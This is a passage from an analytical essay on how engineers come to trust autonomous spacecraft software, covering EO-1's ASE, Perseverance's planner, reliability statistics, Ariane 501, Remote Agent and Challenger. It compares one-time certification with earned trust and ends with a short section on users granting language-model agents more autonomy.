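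After 2005, CASPER's own code was reused less than its engineers had hoped. They wanted to use ASE on the Mars Odyssey orbiter, but its computer was too limited for the planner, which left only the science detectors. CASPER flew again on IPEX, a small demonstration satellite, for about 14 months from 2013. There it worked with a different execution program instead of SCL (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*).

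The most important later planner is the one on Perseverance, which took over the rover's schedule in October 2023. It deals with a problem the engineers had seen on Curiosity. That rover starts each activity at a fixed time, and planners allow generously for how long each one will take. In several campaigns that engineers studied, activities finished more than 20 per cent early on average, and the rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next fixed time. Perseverance's planner can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep. It works in rounds:

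1. It reads the rover's current state, including the battery charge and which activities have finished.
2. It takes the remaining activities in an order of priority that people have set.
3. For each activity, it finds the times that satisfy every constraint. The rover must be awake, for example, and the motors must be warm enough.
4. It puts the activity at the earliest such time and does not move it again in that round. If there is no suitable time, it leaves the activity out.
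5. It starts a new round when something changes, such as an activity failing or ending early.

Unlike the new planner, CASPER started from a schedule with conflicts and moved or deleted activities until no conflicts remained. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) gives a case that the new planner handles badly. Activity A can run at any time, activity B can run only at the start of the plan, and they can't run together. If A has the higher priority, the new planner puts it at the start and B is lost, whereas CASPER could have moved A. The designers accepted such losses because the new planner runs quickly on a slow computer and its results are fairly predictable to the rover's operators, who can give B the higher priority.

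| | From EO-1 | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Code | None mentioned | Timeline code from MEXEC, a prototype for a mission to Europa; flight software from Curiosity |
| Design | The general idea of re-planning on board | A simpler scheduling method |
| Experience | Steve Chien and Gregg Rabideau worked on both planners | Years of operating Curiosity and Perseverance |
| Willingness | A precedent of more than 12 years | A need to waste less of the rover's time |

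The engineers tested Perseverance's new planner afresh. EO-1's tests had mostly run ASE through whole scenarios under varied conditions. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) calls this approach "not sufficient" for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex, its surroundings vary more, and its activities are harder to predict. Most of the team's 182 test cases therefore examined one ability at a time, such as heating a motor or waking the rover. The team also took plans that Perseverance had already carried out over about 500 sols and converted them for the new planner. It used these in place of formal randomised tests, which it would have considered critical if the planner had been needed at landing.

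Testing turned up 59 problems, and six more anomalies appeared in flight. The developers had long experience with onboard planning but still made new mistakes in new code, although their experience presumably helped them know where to look. After three short trials on Mars in mid-2023, the planner went into regular use. By 29 January 2025, it had run 257 plans covering 429 sols, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to the old method. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

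If the ASE team's claim about future managers means that they will accept only planners whose code has a substantial flight record, Perseverance is a counterexample. The closest thing its planning code had to a flight record was that of MEXEC, which ran on a small satellite for about two weeks in 2019. The weaker claim that EO-1's example made approval easier is plausible. The planner's engineers regularly cite EO-1 as one of its predecessors, but they describe no decision that depended on it. The reasons they give are the time wasted on Curiosity and the results of their own tests.

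In July 2025, a briefcase-sized satellite called CogniSAT-6 looked ahead along its orbit, found the clouds and pointed its camera at clear ground within 90 seconds. Chien leads this work too, and avoiding clouds was one of ASE's first tasks. But JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) names tests on the International Space Station and work with data from the Rosetta comet mission as forerunners, and does not mention EO-1. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) does not mention it either, and describes a neural network for finding clouds, where ASE used fixed thresholds. The two projects share a leading engineer and a purpose, so CogniSAT-6 may have benefited from experience with ASE, but there is no sign that it reused ASE's code.

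### What 3,000 uses without a loss show

Even when the code is the same, a clean record supports a weaker claim than most people expect. By August 2005, ASE had collected data over 3,000 times since its validation without losing the satellite. (JPL's table lists 2,700 pictures, which would change the result only slightly.) Suppose each use has the same unknown chance p of losing the satellite, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a loss is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

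The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean record would have been only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 uses, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or one loss in 1,000 uses. At that rate, the satellite would have only a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of surviving the next 3,000 uses. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate this high at the usual level of confidence.

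A longer record lowers the bound but does not remove this difficulty. ASE had taken over 67,000 pictures by the end of the mission, which gives a bound of about one loss per 22,000 pictures. At that rate, a loss would again be 95 per cent likely over another 67,000 pictures.

The choice of unit can make a record look better than it is. Perseverance's planner had run 257 plans by January 2025 without the loss of the rover, so the upper bound on the risk of loss is about 1.2 per cent per plan. Counting its 6,917 rounds of scheduling instead gives a bound of 0.04 per cent per round. The second figure is 27 times smaller, but both come from the same 429 sols, and both allow a chance of loss as high as 95 per cent over the next 429.

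A Bayesian calculation asks a different question, namely how likely the next 3,000 uses are to go well given the record and what someone believed beforehand. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean uses, the chance of m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n and m both 3,000, this is 3,001/6,001, or about one half. That is much higher than 5 per cent because it averages over all possible rates instead of assuming the worst one that fits the record. However, no manager would accept even odds of losing a satellite that cost over $100 million. The prior is also strange. It implies that, before the first flight, there was an even chance that ASE would destroy the satellite more than half the times it was used.

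Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same odds for software that runs continuously. Someone who starts with little prior knowledge and sees the software run for a long period without failure should expect about a 50 per cent chance of failure in the next period of the same length. They concluded that anyone who claims much higher reliability must rely heavily on what they believed before the software ran.

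Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Engineers may want such software to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because testing cannot show that the programs fail independently enough for the calculation to be valid.

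### A new release is a new record

The calculation is valid only if the software stays the same. ASE changed with each release, so only uses since the latest release count in full.

The older releases' flight record deserves some weight, since most of the code was the same. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the old system's record with an assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. As a rough example, suppose an engineer is 95 per cent confident that the old release meets a certain failure rate, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is at least as good. In the worst case, the two doubts add up, leaving 85 per cent confidence that the new release meets the rate. The 90 per cent has to come from reviewing and testing the change, because the old record contains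 no information about it.

The 3,000 uses are evidence about CASPER together with everything else that was running at the time. In June 2005, for example, SCL closed the instrument covers after CASPER had left them open, and fault protection backed up both programs. The bound from those uses therefore does not apply to IPEX, which flew CASPER with a different execution program.

A change in a system's authority can limit what its flight heritage proves, just as a change in its code can. Perseverance's team planned to release its planner in phases. In the first, the planner would mainly finish activities early and let the rover sleep. Later it would also be able to add optional activities or lengthen a drive if there was energy to spare. Even after years of the first phase, the team would know fairly little about how well the planner decides when to keep the rover working.

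### Ariane 501 and Ingenuity

Unchanged code can fail when its surroundings change. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket (flight 501) broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off with four scientific satellites on board. The European inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software for measuring the rocket's motion. Engineers had reused it from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It failed as follows:

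1. A routine for aligning the instruments before launch kept running after lift-off. It had no purpose in flight on Ariane 5, but an old requirement from Ariane 4 kept it on for about 40 seconds.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit space the program tried to put it in, which could hold values only up to 32,767.
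3. The program had no protection against this error, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way.
4. The main computer treated the failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

Engineers had deliberately left the number unprotected because it could not grow that large on Ariane 4. Every Ariane 4 flight confirmed this, but only at Ariane 4's speeds. Ten times as many flights would have lowered the statistical bound tenfold and still not revealed the fault. A ground test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have revealed it, but nobody ran one before the launch, partly because the unit had already worked on Ariane 4.

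The Mars helicopter Ingenuity encountered unfamiliar conditions even though the vehicle stayed the same. NASA had planned up to five flights to show that a helicopter could fly in the thin Martian air, and Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. It estimated its own motion by tracking pebbles and other ground features with a downward-pointing camera. Engineers had designed this method for flat, textured ground, and it worked there. By January 2024 the helicopter had reached steep ripples of almost featureless sand, where Flight 71 ended early. On 18 January, the team sent it on a short vertical hop to determine its location. It landed hard and broke its rotor blades.

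JPL's investigators concluded that the camera had most likely found too few features to track. The helicopter's estimate of its motion was then wrong, and it touched down while moving sideways too fast and hit the slope of a ripple. After 71 flights without a loss, the 95 per cent upper bound on the loss rate was still about one in 24 flights, so the accident did not contradict the record. The previous flight had run into trouble over similar ground, and it was better evidence about the next flight than the dozens made over better terrain.

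Each step in a staged expansion lets software do something it has not done before, so earlier flight experience is only partial evidence that the step will work. When Perseverance's team raised AutoNav's slope limit in 2024, the kilometres already driven on the flatter crater floor were good evidence about the computer, cameras and path planner, but poor evidence about grip on a steep, loose slope.

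### Uses that are neither independent nor random

Pictures that share a plan can fail together, as happened in February 2005 when one fault in CASPER lost 11 scenes. If ASE's pictures came in plans of 20 that succeeded or failed as a group, 3,000 pictures would be only 150 independent trials. The bound would then be 2 per cent per plan, though the risk over another equally long period would be unchanged.

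Faults that build up over time are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a counter in the software overflows after 60 days of continuous running. By April 2005, ASE's longest continuous run was three weeks, and each restart would have reset the counter. ASE could take thousands of pictures without any sign of the fault, which would then appear in the first run to reach 60 days. Whether flight exposes such a fault depends on the length of the longest runs and hardly at all on the number of pictures.

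The rover drivers' choices also affect AutoNav's record. They decide when to use it, and they reserve it for ground that suits it. Here is an invented example, in which a failure means a drive that leaves the rover stuck:

| | Chance of failure per drive | Share of drives when drivers choose | Share if AutoNav made every drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ground | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| Hard ground | 1 in 20 | 5% | 40% |
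| Overall | | About 1 in 290 | About 1 in 49 |

AutoNav's failure rate is six times as high when nobody keeps it off difficult terrain, even though the software is the same. Someone who saw only its record from drives where people kept it off such terrain might propose letting it make every drive, which would remove the human judgement that produced the good record.

Drivers didn't only use the software on terrain they knew to be easy. Spirit's drivers used AutoNav beyond a crater rim because they couldn't see the ground on the far side. The flight record is good evidence for continuing to operate this way, with similar drivers making similar choices. But it reflects the work of people and software together, so it becomes unreliable when people have a smaller role.

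Selection can also apply to whole systems. If 20 programs each had a failure rate at the 0.1 per cent bound, about one would by luck get through 3,000 uses without failing, and that one would be offered to the next mission as proven. This is probably a minor concern for onboard planners. Reich and Chien list only four space missions that flew one before Perseverance, so few failures could have been overlooked.

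### What can replace a longer record

The evidence needed to trust a system depends on how much harm a failure could do, and engineers know things about a design that they did not learn by counting flights. Otherwise, the objections above would mean that EO-1's managers should never have let ASE run the satellite, since no practical number of flights could have shown that it was safe.

If a mission will accept the loss of one picture in 100, then by the 3/n rule 300 uses without a loss are enough to show that the software meets this standard. EO-1 could complete that many within months. If the mission will accept only a 1 per cent chance of losing the satellite over the next 3,000 uses, the limit is one loss in 300,000 uses. Showing that the software meets this limit would take about 900,000 uses without a loss, which EO-1 could never have completed because it is more than 13 times the number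 of pictures ASE took in all its years of operation.

Limits on harm can greatly reduce the number of uses needed to show that ASE is safe enough. If fault protection saves the satellite from all but one in 1,000 dangerous commands, ASE needs to issue no more than one dangerous command in 300 uses, and about 900 uses would be enough to show this. But the engineers would also need grounds for the figure of one in 1,000, and for believing that fault protection doesn't fail in the same situations as ASE. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since flight counts can't establish that independence. On EO-1 the grounds came from the design, which gave fault protection its own rules and processor.

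Analysis can sometimes settle a question that flights could not. Perseverance's engineers needed to know that their planner would always finish a round of scheduling, because a round that never ended would take time from the rover's other software. They replaced one calculation that worked by repeated approximation with a simple table, and showed that every part of the method has a limited number of steps. If the code matches the analysis, the result holds for every possible plan, including those the rover will never run. It doesn't show that the schedules are good. The team also gave up a feature that would have used the rover's time slightly better, because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

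Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, show how to combine this kind of knowledge with a flight record. An assessor states only one prior belief, the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. The method then assumes the worst about everything else. Applied to 3,000 clean uses, it guarantees these chances of getting through 3,000 more:

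| Prior probability of no fatal fault | Guaranteed chance of 3,000 more clean uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

The guarantee works because the most worrying fault is neither frequent nor very rare. A frequent fault would already have appeared, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for another 3,000 uses. If the prior probability of no fault is 50 per cent, the worst case is a fault that occurs about once in 3,400 uses. Software with that fault has a 41 per cent chance of a clean record, so the record raises the probability of no fault to 71 per cent. Adding the chance that a fault exists but stays hidden again gives an 83 per cent chance that the next 3,000 uses will also be clean.

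The same 3,000 flights can therefore justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on the engineers' prior, meaning how confident they had reason to be before the first flight. That prior has to come from reviews, ground tests, analysis of the design, and barriers such as EO-1's separate processor. It also has to apply to the new conditions. A high prior for Ariane 5's reused software would have been wrong because it would have applied only to the old ones. An engineer who bases the prior on the software's good flight record and then updates it with the same flights counts the evidence twice.

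## Earned trust against one-time certification

Before software is first used, it has no flight record, so certification relies on reviews, ground tests and analysis of the design. In one-time certification, people then treat the decision as final for that version of the software and that use. Under earned trust, they grant the software a little authority, look at the results, and decide again.

### What certification involves

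Software on an airliner normally has to meet DO-178C, or *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), a standard from the American organisation RTCA. Engineers first work out what the worst failure of the software could do to the aircraft. The answer puts the software at one of five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The work has four main elements:

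1. A fixed version. The approval covers one build of the software. If engineers change it, they have to analyse what the change affects and repeat that part of the work.
2. Stated requirements. Every requirement needs code and tests, and engineers have to justify or remove any code that no requirement explains.
3. Evidence. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.
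4. Independent review. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the author has to check the work.

The rule about conditions keeps the number of tests manageable. Suppose a laser may fire only if the arm is stowed, the beam is clear of the rover and the Sun is far enough away. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three hold, and three in which a different condition fails alone. A program that ignored the arm's position would fail the test in which the arm is not stowed.

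Meeting DO-178C does not establish how often software will fail, and the standard assigns no failure rates to its software levels. It lets developers offer a record of past service as part of their evidence if the software was stable, the conditions were similar and users reliably reported problems.

NASA's equivalent is NPR 7150.2, *NASA Software Engineering Requirements*, first issued in September 2004, four months after ASE passed its validation. It sorts software into classes by purpose, with human spaceflight at the top, and sets rules for requirements, version control and testing. The most important projects also need checks by a separate NASA team. A project can ask to be excused from a rule, but an engineer outside its line of management must approve the request.

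NASA reviews its science missions internally, and no outside body licenses them. A NASA standard for Goddard Space Flight Center lists about a dozen reviews, from system requirements to operational readiness. Under an older version of the standard, Goddard's managers could skip the earliest review or replace it with a management review. More recently, according to NASA, headquarters officials, site engineers and safety staff cleared an autonomy program called ASTRA to fly on a commercial satellite.

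ASE and the rovers also had to pass such gates before any trial. A review board approved AEGIS for Opportunity, for example. On EO-1, specialists reviewed the hazards, and according to Cichy and colleagues, every new build had to run without an identified failure for at least a simulated year on workstations, a simulated month on laboratory computers and a week on the flight testbeds. But each test case covered seven days, so the week on the testbeds, which were the most realistic machines, amounted to about one case. A separate program checked the commands only for broken safety rules. Programmers wrote it without using the models in CASPER or SCL, so that it would not automatically repeat errors in those models.

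Both approaches therefore begin with an approval step, and they differ in what happens afterwards. Suppose two teams run the same tests and then let a rover drive itself on slopes of up to 16 degrees. One team treats that limit as settled unless the software changes. The other plans to raise or lower it after seeing results from Mars. In practice, certification is rarely so final. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two years after certifying it, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months.

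### The case for earned trust

The argument for widening authority in steps has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Use reveals faults that tests miss.
2. People can keep the early errors cheap.
3. As authority widens, evidence grows at least as fast as the harm that an error could do.
4. People can withdraw authority if the results are bad.
5. It is therefore reasonable to widen authority in steps, each based on results from the one before.

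The argument depends on all four premises. If use revealed nothing new, for instance, a trial would only add risk. And if nobody could withdraw the authority, bad results would come too late to act on.

#### Faults that appear in use

JPL tested ASE in orbit partly because ground tests are a poor match for software that must handle an unknown environment under tight time limits. For example, SCL's memory manager, which allocates the computer's memory, had already worked on another NASA mission, FUSE, but according to *Safe Agents in Space*, early flights on EO-1 showed that it was slowing SCL down considerably. The engineers replaced it with the one CASPER used.

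However, use reveals a fault only if the fault occurs and somebody notices. In 300 trial uses, a fault that occurs once in 100 uses has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has a chance of only 0.3 per cent. Suppose that a careful analysis of the design has a 50 per cent chance of finding either fault, because it doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs. The trial is then more likely than the analysis to find faults that occur more than about once in 430 uses, and the analysis is more likely to find rarer ones, which may include one that would destroy the spacecraft.

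This objection limits the premise but doesn't refute it. Operational use is poor at exposing rare faults, but it is good at exposing common ones and wrong assumptions. Analysts and testers work from a description of the spacecraft, and on EO-1 that description was sometimes wrong. For example, EO-1's simulated transmitter was faulty, and another thousand runs with it would have passed as easily as the first ones.

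#### Cheap errors and single chances

EO-1 could tolerate mistakes. According to Sherwood and colleagues, it had completed over 18,000 data collections by 2004, against an original target of 1,000. Most of ASE's errors lost a few pictures at worst.

A landing offers no such opportunity. It happens once, and there is no cheap first attempt. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, points to recent Mars mission failures attributed to software faults. A JPL review board concluded in 2000 that Mars Polar Lander, lost the previous December, had most probably failed in this way:

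1. The lander's legs sprang open about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt made a sensor signal a touchdown.
2. The software stored that signal.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the stored one, and switched off the engines.

The premise is false for landings, so the argument for earned trust doesn't apply to them. Engineers can still do some of the learning where errors do less damage. In 2014, for example, JPL tested a version of Perseverance's landing navigation on a small rocket over the California desert. But people must still approve the system before the landing, using such trials as evidence.

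Prior approval was the only option for Mars Polar Lander's landing, but the mission also shows how such approval can fail. Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, but the software's written requirements did not mention this. A ground test of the legs did not reveal the fault because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

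#### Evidence and harm

The premise about evidence and harm is the hardest to satisfy. Evidence accumulates one use at a time, but a single new permission can multiply the possible harm. Based on JPL's price for a picture, if EO-1's team had moved from decisions that could lose a picture to ones that could lose the satellite, the possible loss would have risen about 100,000-fold. No feasible number of successful pictures could justify that step by itself, for the statistical reasons that apply to any flight record.

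Missions can also end before they provide any evidence. Three Corner Sat, a small university mission, carried both CASPER and SCL, but a deployment failure destroyed its spacecraft in December 2004, as Chien and colleagues note.

Supporters of earned trust can reply that when a new step could do much more harm, a team can limit the harm instead of gathering much more evidence. EO-1's managers gave ASE full-time control, but people kept control of orbit burns for all 13 years. AEGIS could use a laser only with separate checks on the beam. In both cases, longer use justified more decisions of a similar kind, while the worst outcome stayed about the same. The premise can therefore hold for steps within such limits, but a team has to justify the limits themselves mainly through analysis and testing before use.

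#### Whether people will withdraw authority

People may be able to withdraw authority from an onboard system but unwilling to do so. One reason is that they depend on it, as on EO-1 after the mission cut its operations staff. The obvious protection is to make sure people can still do the work themselves. Perseverance's drivers stay able to do so as part of their normal work, because they still choose the path for about a quarter of the distance.

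Another reason is that people get used to warning signs. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had partly eaten away one of the rings. They ran tests and concluded that the damage left a safe margin. They found more damage after later flights, and analysed and accepted that too. In January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

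Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before, and each successful flight seemed to confirm that judgment. Managers claimed a safety factor of three because, in tests, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst damage then under discussion. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

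EO-1's history is uncomfortably similar to the shuttle's in some ways. Over about two years, the team shortened its deadline for resuming after an unexplained fault, removed some of ASE's checks and narrowed its testing. It had a sensible reason each time, as the shuttle's engineers did. The important differences are that the EO-1 team found the causes of both serious faults, and that EO-1 carried no crew.

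A staged programme can guard against this drift by comparing results with the original expectation as well as the previous step. It also helps to write down in advance which results would reduce the software's authority, and to give that decision to someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the software running. The premise about withdrawal depends on such arrangements. EO-1's engineers had a written standard for success, but their accounts describe no equivalent standard for taking authority away.

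### The case for certification

#### People who never agreed to a trial

If ASE had lost EO-1, the loss would have fallen mainly on NASA, which had agreed to the experiment, and on the scientists who used the satellite. Airline passengers and the people under the flight path have not agreed to a trial of flight-control software, and they can't inspect the early results or switch the software off. They can reasonably expect the main dangers to have been dealt with before they are exposed.

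NASA accepts this distinction in its own work. It let ASE learn from mistakes with pictures, but the chance that a spacecraft falling back to Earth causes a casualty on the ground must normally be no more than one in 10,000, and a project has to show this in advance.

Certification also exposes people to an experiment, since the first passengers on a new aircraft face any faults the tests missed, though they face fewer than they would without the tests. A stronger objection applies when the existing system is itself dangerous, because delaying a safer replacement also harms people who never agreed to the delay. Protecting outsiders therefore supports a high standard before use, but not always the longest possible wait.

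#### Naming the hazards

Certification makes engineers write down what could go wrong before anything has. In ASE's hazard review, for example, specialists realised that the instruments could overheat or face the Sun, so the team could add safeguards to several layers. If the team had relied on experience alone, it might have discovered the danger of facing the Sun only after an instrument was damaged.

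A list of hazards is limited to what people know or imagine. On EO-1, nobody foresaw the recorder shutdown of November 2003, because it came from an undocumented time limit. A list can also become outdated when a system's authority grows. *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Gates, Seattle Times, 2019) reported that Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX described software that could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. The version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

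The 737 MAX is evidence that an approval must state how much authority it covers, and that people must reopen it when that authority changes. It is weaker evidence against certification in general, though some people use it that way.

#### Remote Agent's deadlock

Certification can also include methods that find faults before they happen. Remote Agent is the best example in spaceflight, although its support for certification is less clear-cut than it first appears.

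Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11 a.m. California time on 17 May 1999. It ran well for most of a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. the next morning, according to SpaceDaily (1999), the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The part that issued commands had stopped, though other parts were still running. The spacecraft was healthy, so the team left the software on while it collected data, and halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m.

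The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. It came from a small gap between checking for an event and waiting for it:

1. Task A checks whether task B has sent a signal. It hasn't.
2. Before A starts to wait, B sends the signal. Nobody is waiting, so the signal has no effect.
3. A starts to wait for a signal that has already gone.
4. B eventually needs something from A, and waits too.

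The fix is to stop other tasks from running between the check and the start of the wait. Tests can easily miss this kind of fault because it depends on exact timing. If the gap lasts 50 microseconds and the signal can arrive at any moment within one second, the chance of hitting the gap is one in 20,000. If each test run contains one such moment, there is an 86 per cent chance that 3,000 runs will all miss the fault. Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team told McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug.

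A model checker, by contrast, is a program that explores the possible orders of events in a simplified description of the software, however unlikely they are. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a computer can cover them all. Early in Remote Agent's development, analysts at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN on the module that carries out plans, which Havelund (2001) describes in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that SPIN found five timing errors of this general kind, and that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found them.

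The error that stopped Remote Agent in flight had the same form as one of those five, but it was in a neighbouring part of the code that the analysts had not examined. After the flight, a second team quickly found the error using similar tools. Havelund and colleagues conclude that such tools can find errors that actually cause a spacecraft to lose some of its functions.

This is strong evidence that a method used before flight could have found the fault, but weaker evidence that certification would have found it, because a certifier would have had to require the analysis for that part of the code. The analysis was also laborious, since analysts had to simplify the program by hand and translate it into SPIN's language. With a third ten-step task, the number of possible orders of steps rises to about 5.6 trillion. Model checkers can merge many of these orders, but analysts still have to leave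 out details, and an error may lie in the details they omit.

Supporters of earned trust can also cite this case. Some 3,000 ground runs had not revealed the fault, but the flight exposed it in less than a day, without damage, on a probe built to test new technology. The team then let Remote Agent fly the probe for another six hours on 21 May without repairing the fault. This was a reasonable risk because the engineers knew the cause and the second run was short.

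NASA officials claimed that the two runs met all the experiment's objectives. They counted the first run as 29 hours, but Remote Agent could not issue commands for at least the last nine.

The case counts against simply running more of the same tests. The team had many clean runs and a known example of the error, but didn't check the neighbouring code for it. With either approach, an error found in one place is a reason to look for the same pattern everywhere else.

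### Two mixed schemes

Regulators have begun to combine prior approval with learning from use, because software built by machine learning often changes after its first release.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A learned system stops changing before it goes into service, so engineers can assess a fixed version in much the usual way. A learning system keeps changing in service, so a single approval at the start can't cover its later versions. The FAA therefore expects such systems to need continuing assurance.

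The roadmap also proposes that the FAA start with uses where a failure does little harm and apply what it learns there to riskier ones. Its requirements would depend on how much harm a failure could do, so they would be stricter for an airliner than for a small aircraft.

This resembles staged expansion, but it mostly builds a track record for the regulator's methods rather than for individual systems. Suppose a program that suggests fuel-saving routes works well for three years. The FAA might learn how to test such programs, and then use the same tests on a program that helps to land the aircraft. The landing program would still have to pass them, because the route program's good record would not count as evidence that a different program can land safely. This approach avoids the worst mistake in arguments from flight heritage, but it gives an individual system no direct way to earn more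 authority. The roadmap is also a plan for developing rules, and doesn't approve anything itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more specific scheme. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device needs a new approval. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), asks for three parts:

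1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results that each one must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other.

A hypothetical program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new models of scanner and release the new version to hospitals without another application, but only if it still detects at least 92 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumours as well, it needs a new approval, because that is a different use.

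The scheme makes approval less final but keeps its main advantage, which is that people decide what counts as good enough before they see the results. The fixed test also guards against gradual decline. If a plan required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, a program that began at 95 per cent could fall to 90 after five updates and still pass every time. This is a smaller version of the shuttle's problem. The remedy is to compare every version with the one the regulator approved.

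The scheme offers little protection against surprises, because a manufacturer can plan only for changes it expects, and a test can miss faults in something nobody thought to measure. A planned test would probably also have missed the fault in ASE's early 2005 release, which the ground testbed could not trigger. Enabling new features one at a time on the spacecraft itself, as Perseverance's team does, protects better against such faults.

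This kind of plan would suit Perseverance's slope limit. Before landing, engineers could have listed the steps for raising the limit from 16 degrees, the simulations required for each step, and the amount of slip that would lower the limit again. The team would have had a procedure ready in 2024, when people had to choose every path for two months, but would still have had to learn on Mars how slippery the slopes were.

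### Conditions that favour each approach

The arguments on both sides depend on facts about the decision that software is to make:

| | Earned trust is better when | Certification is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | The decision recurs many times | It happens once |
| Early errors | They are cheap or reversible | The first one could be disastrous |
| Who bears them | People who accepted the trial | Outsiders who did not |
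| Faults | They are common enough to appear in a trial | They are rare but severe |
| Visibility | People soon see a wrong decision | Errors can stay hidden |
| Knowledge of conditions | Engineers can't reproduce them on the ground | Engineers can specify and test them in advance |
| Withdrawal | A working alternative remains | The mission can't do without the software |

If the decision happens only once, or if the first error could kill people who never accepted the risk, learning by trial can't be justified, whatever the other conditions in the table. Hidden errors are a less serious obstacle because people can often find ways to expose them. EO-1's team exposed the cloud detector's mistakes by keeping the pictures it would have deleted.

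One system may also contain decisions of both kinds. AEGIS's team could reasonably learn how well it chose rocks by using it. Hitting the rover with the laser would be a rare but permanent error, and engineers can describe exactly the conditions under which it could happen, so it makes sense to settle the rule against it before the first shot. Applying one standard of trust to all of AEGIS would be either too strict for choosing rocks or too lax for firing the laser.

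Some decisions suit neither earned trust nor one-time certification. Engineers can't reproduce soft Martian sand well enough on Earth to approve a rover's software in advance, and one bad trial could end the mission, just as soft sand ended Spirit's travels in 2009. Extra safeguards, such as checks on wheel slip, can make some of these decisions safe enough to try. For the rest, withholding the authority is sensible, so drivers still mark the sand themselves.

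## Whether the method carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or command line. Users and companies have been letting agents do more without approval, in steps similar to those on EO-1. The early steps are easier than they were in space, but the results are harder to trust.

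### From approving every command to approving few

Claude, the model that chose waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025, can also write and run software on a user's computer through a program called Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, but users could relax this rule. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so many of them had apparently moved from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

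The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, according to a summary of the study's findings, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The study suggests that people give the models less freedom than the models can handle, but this claim is about capability and doesn't settle how much authority would be safe.

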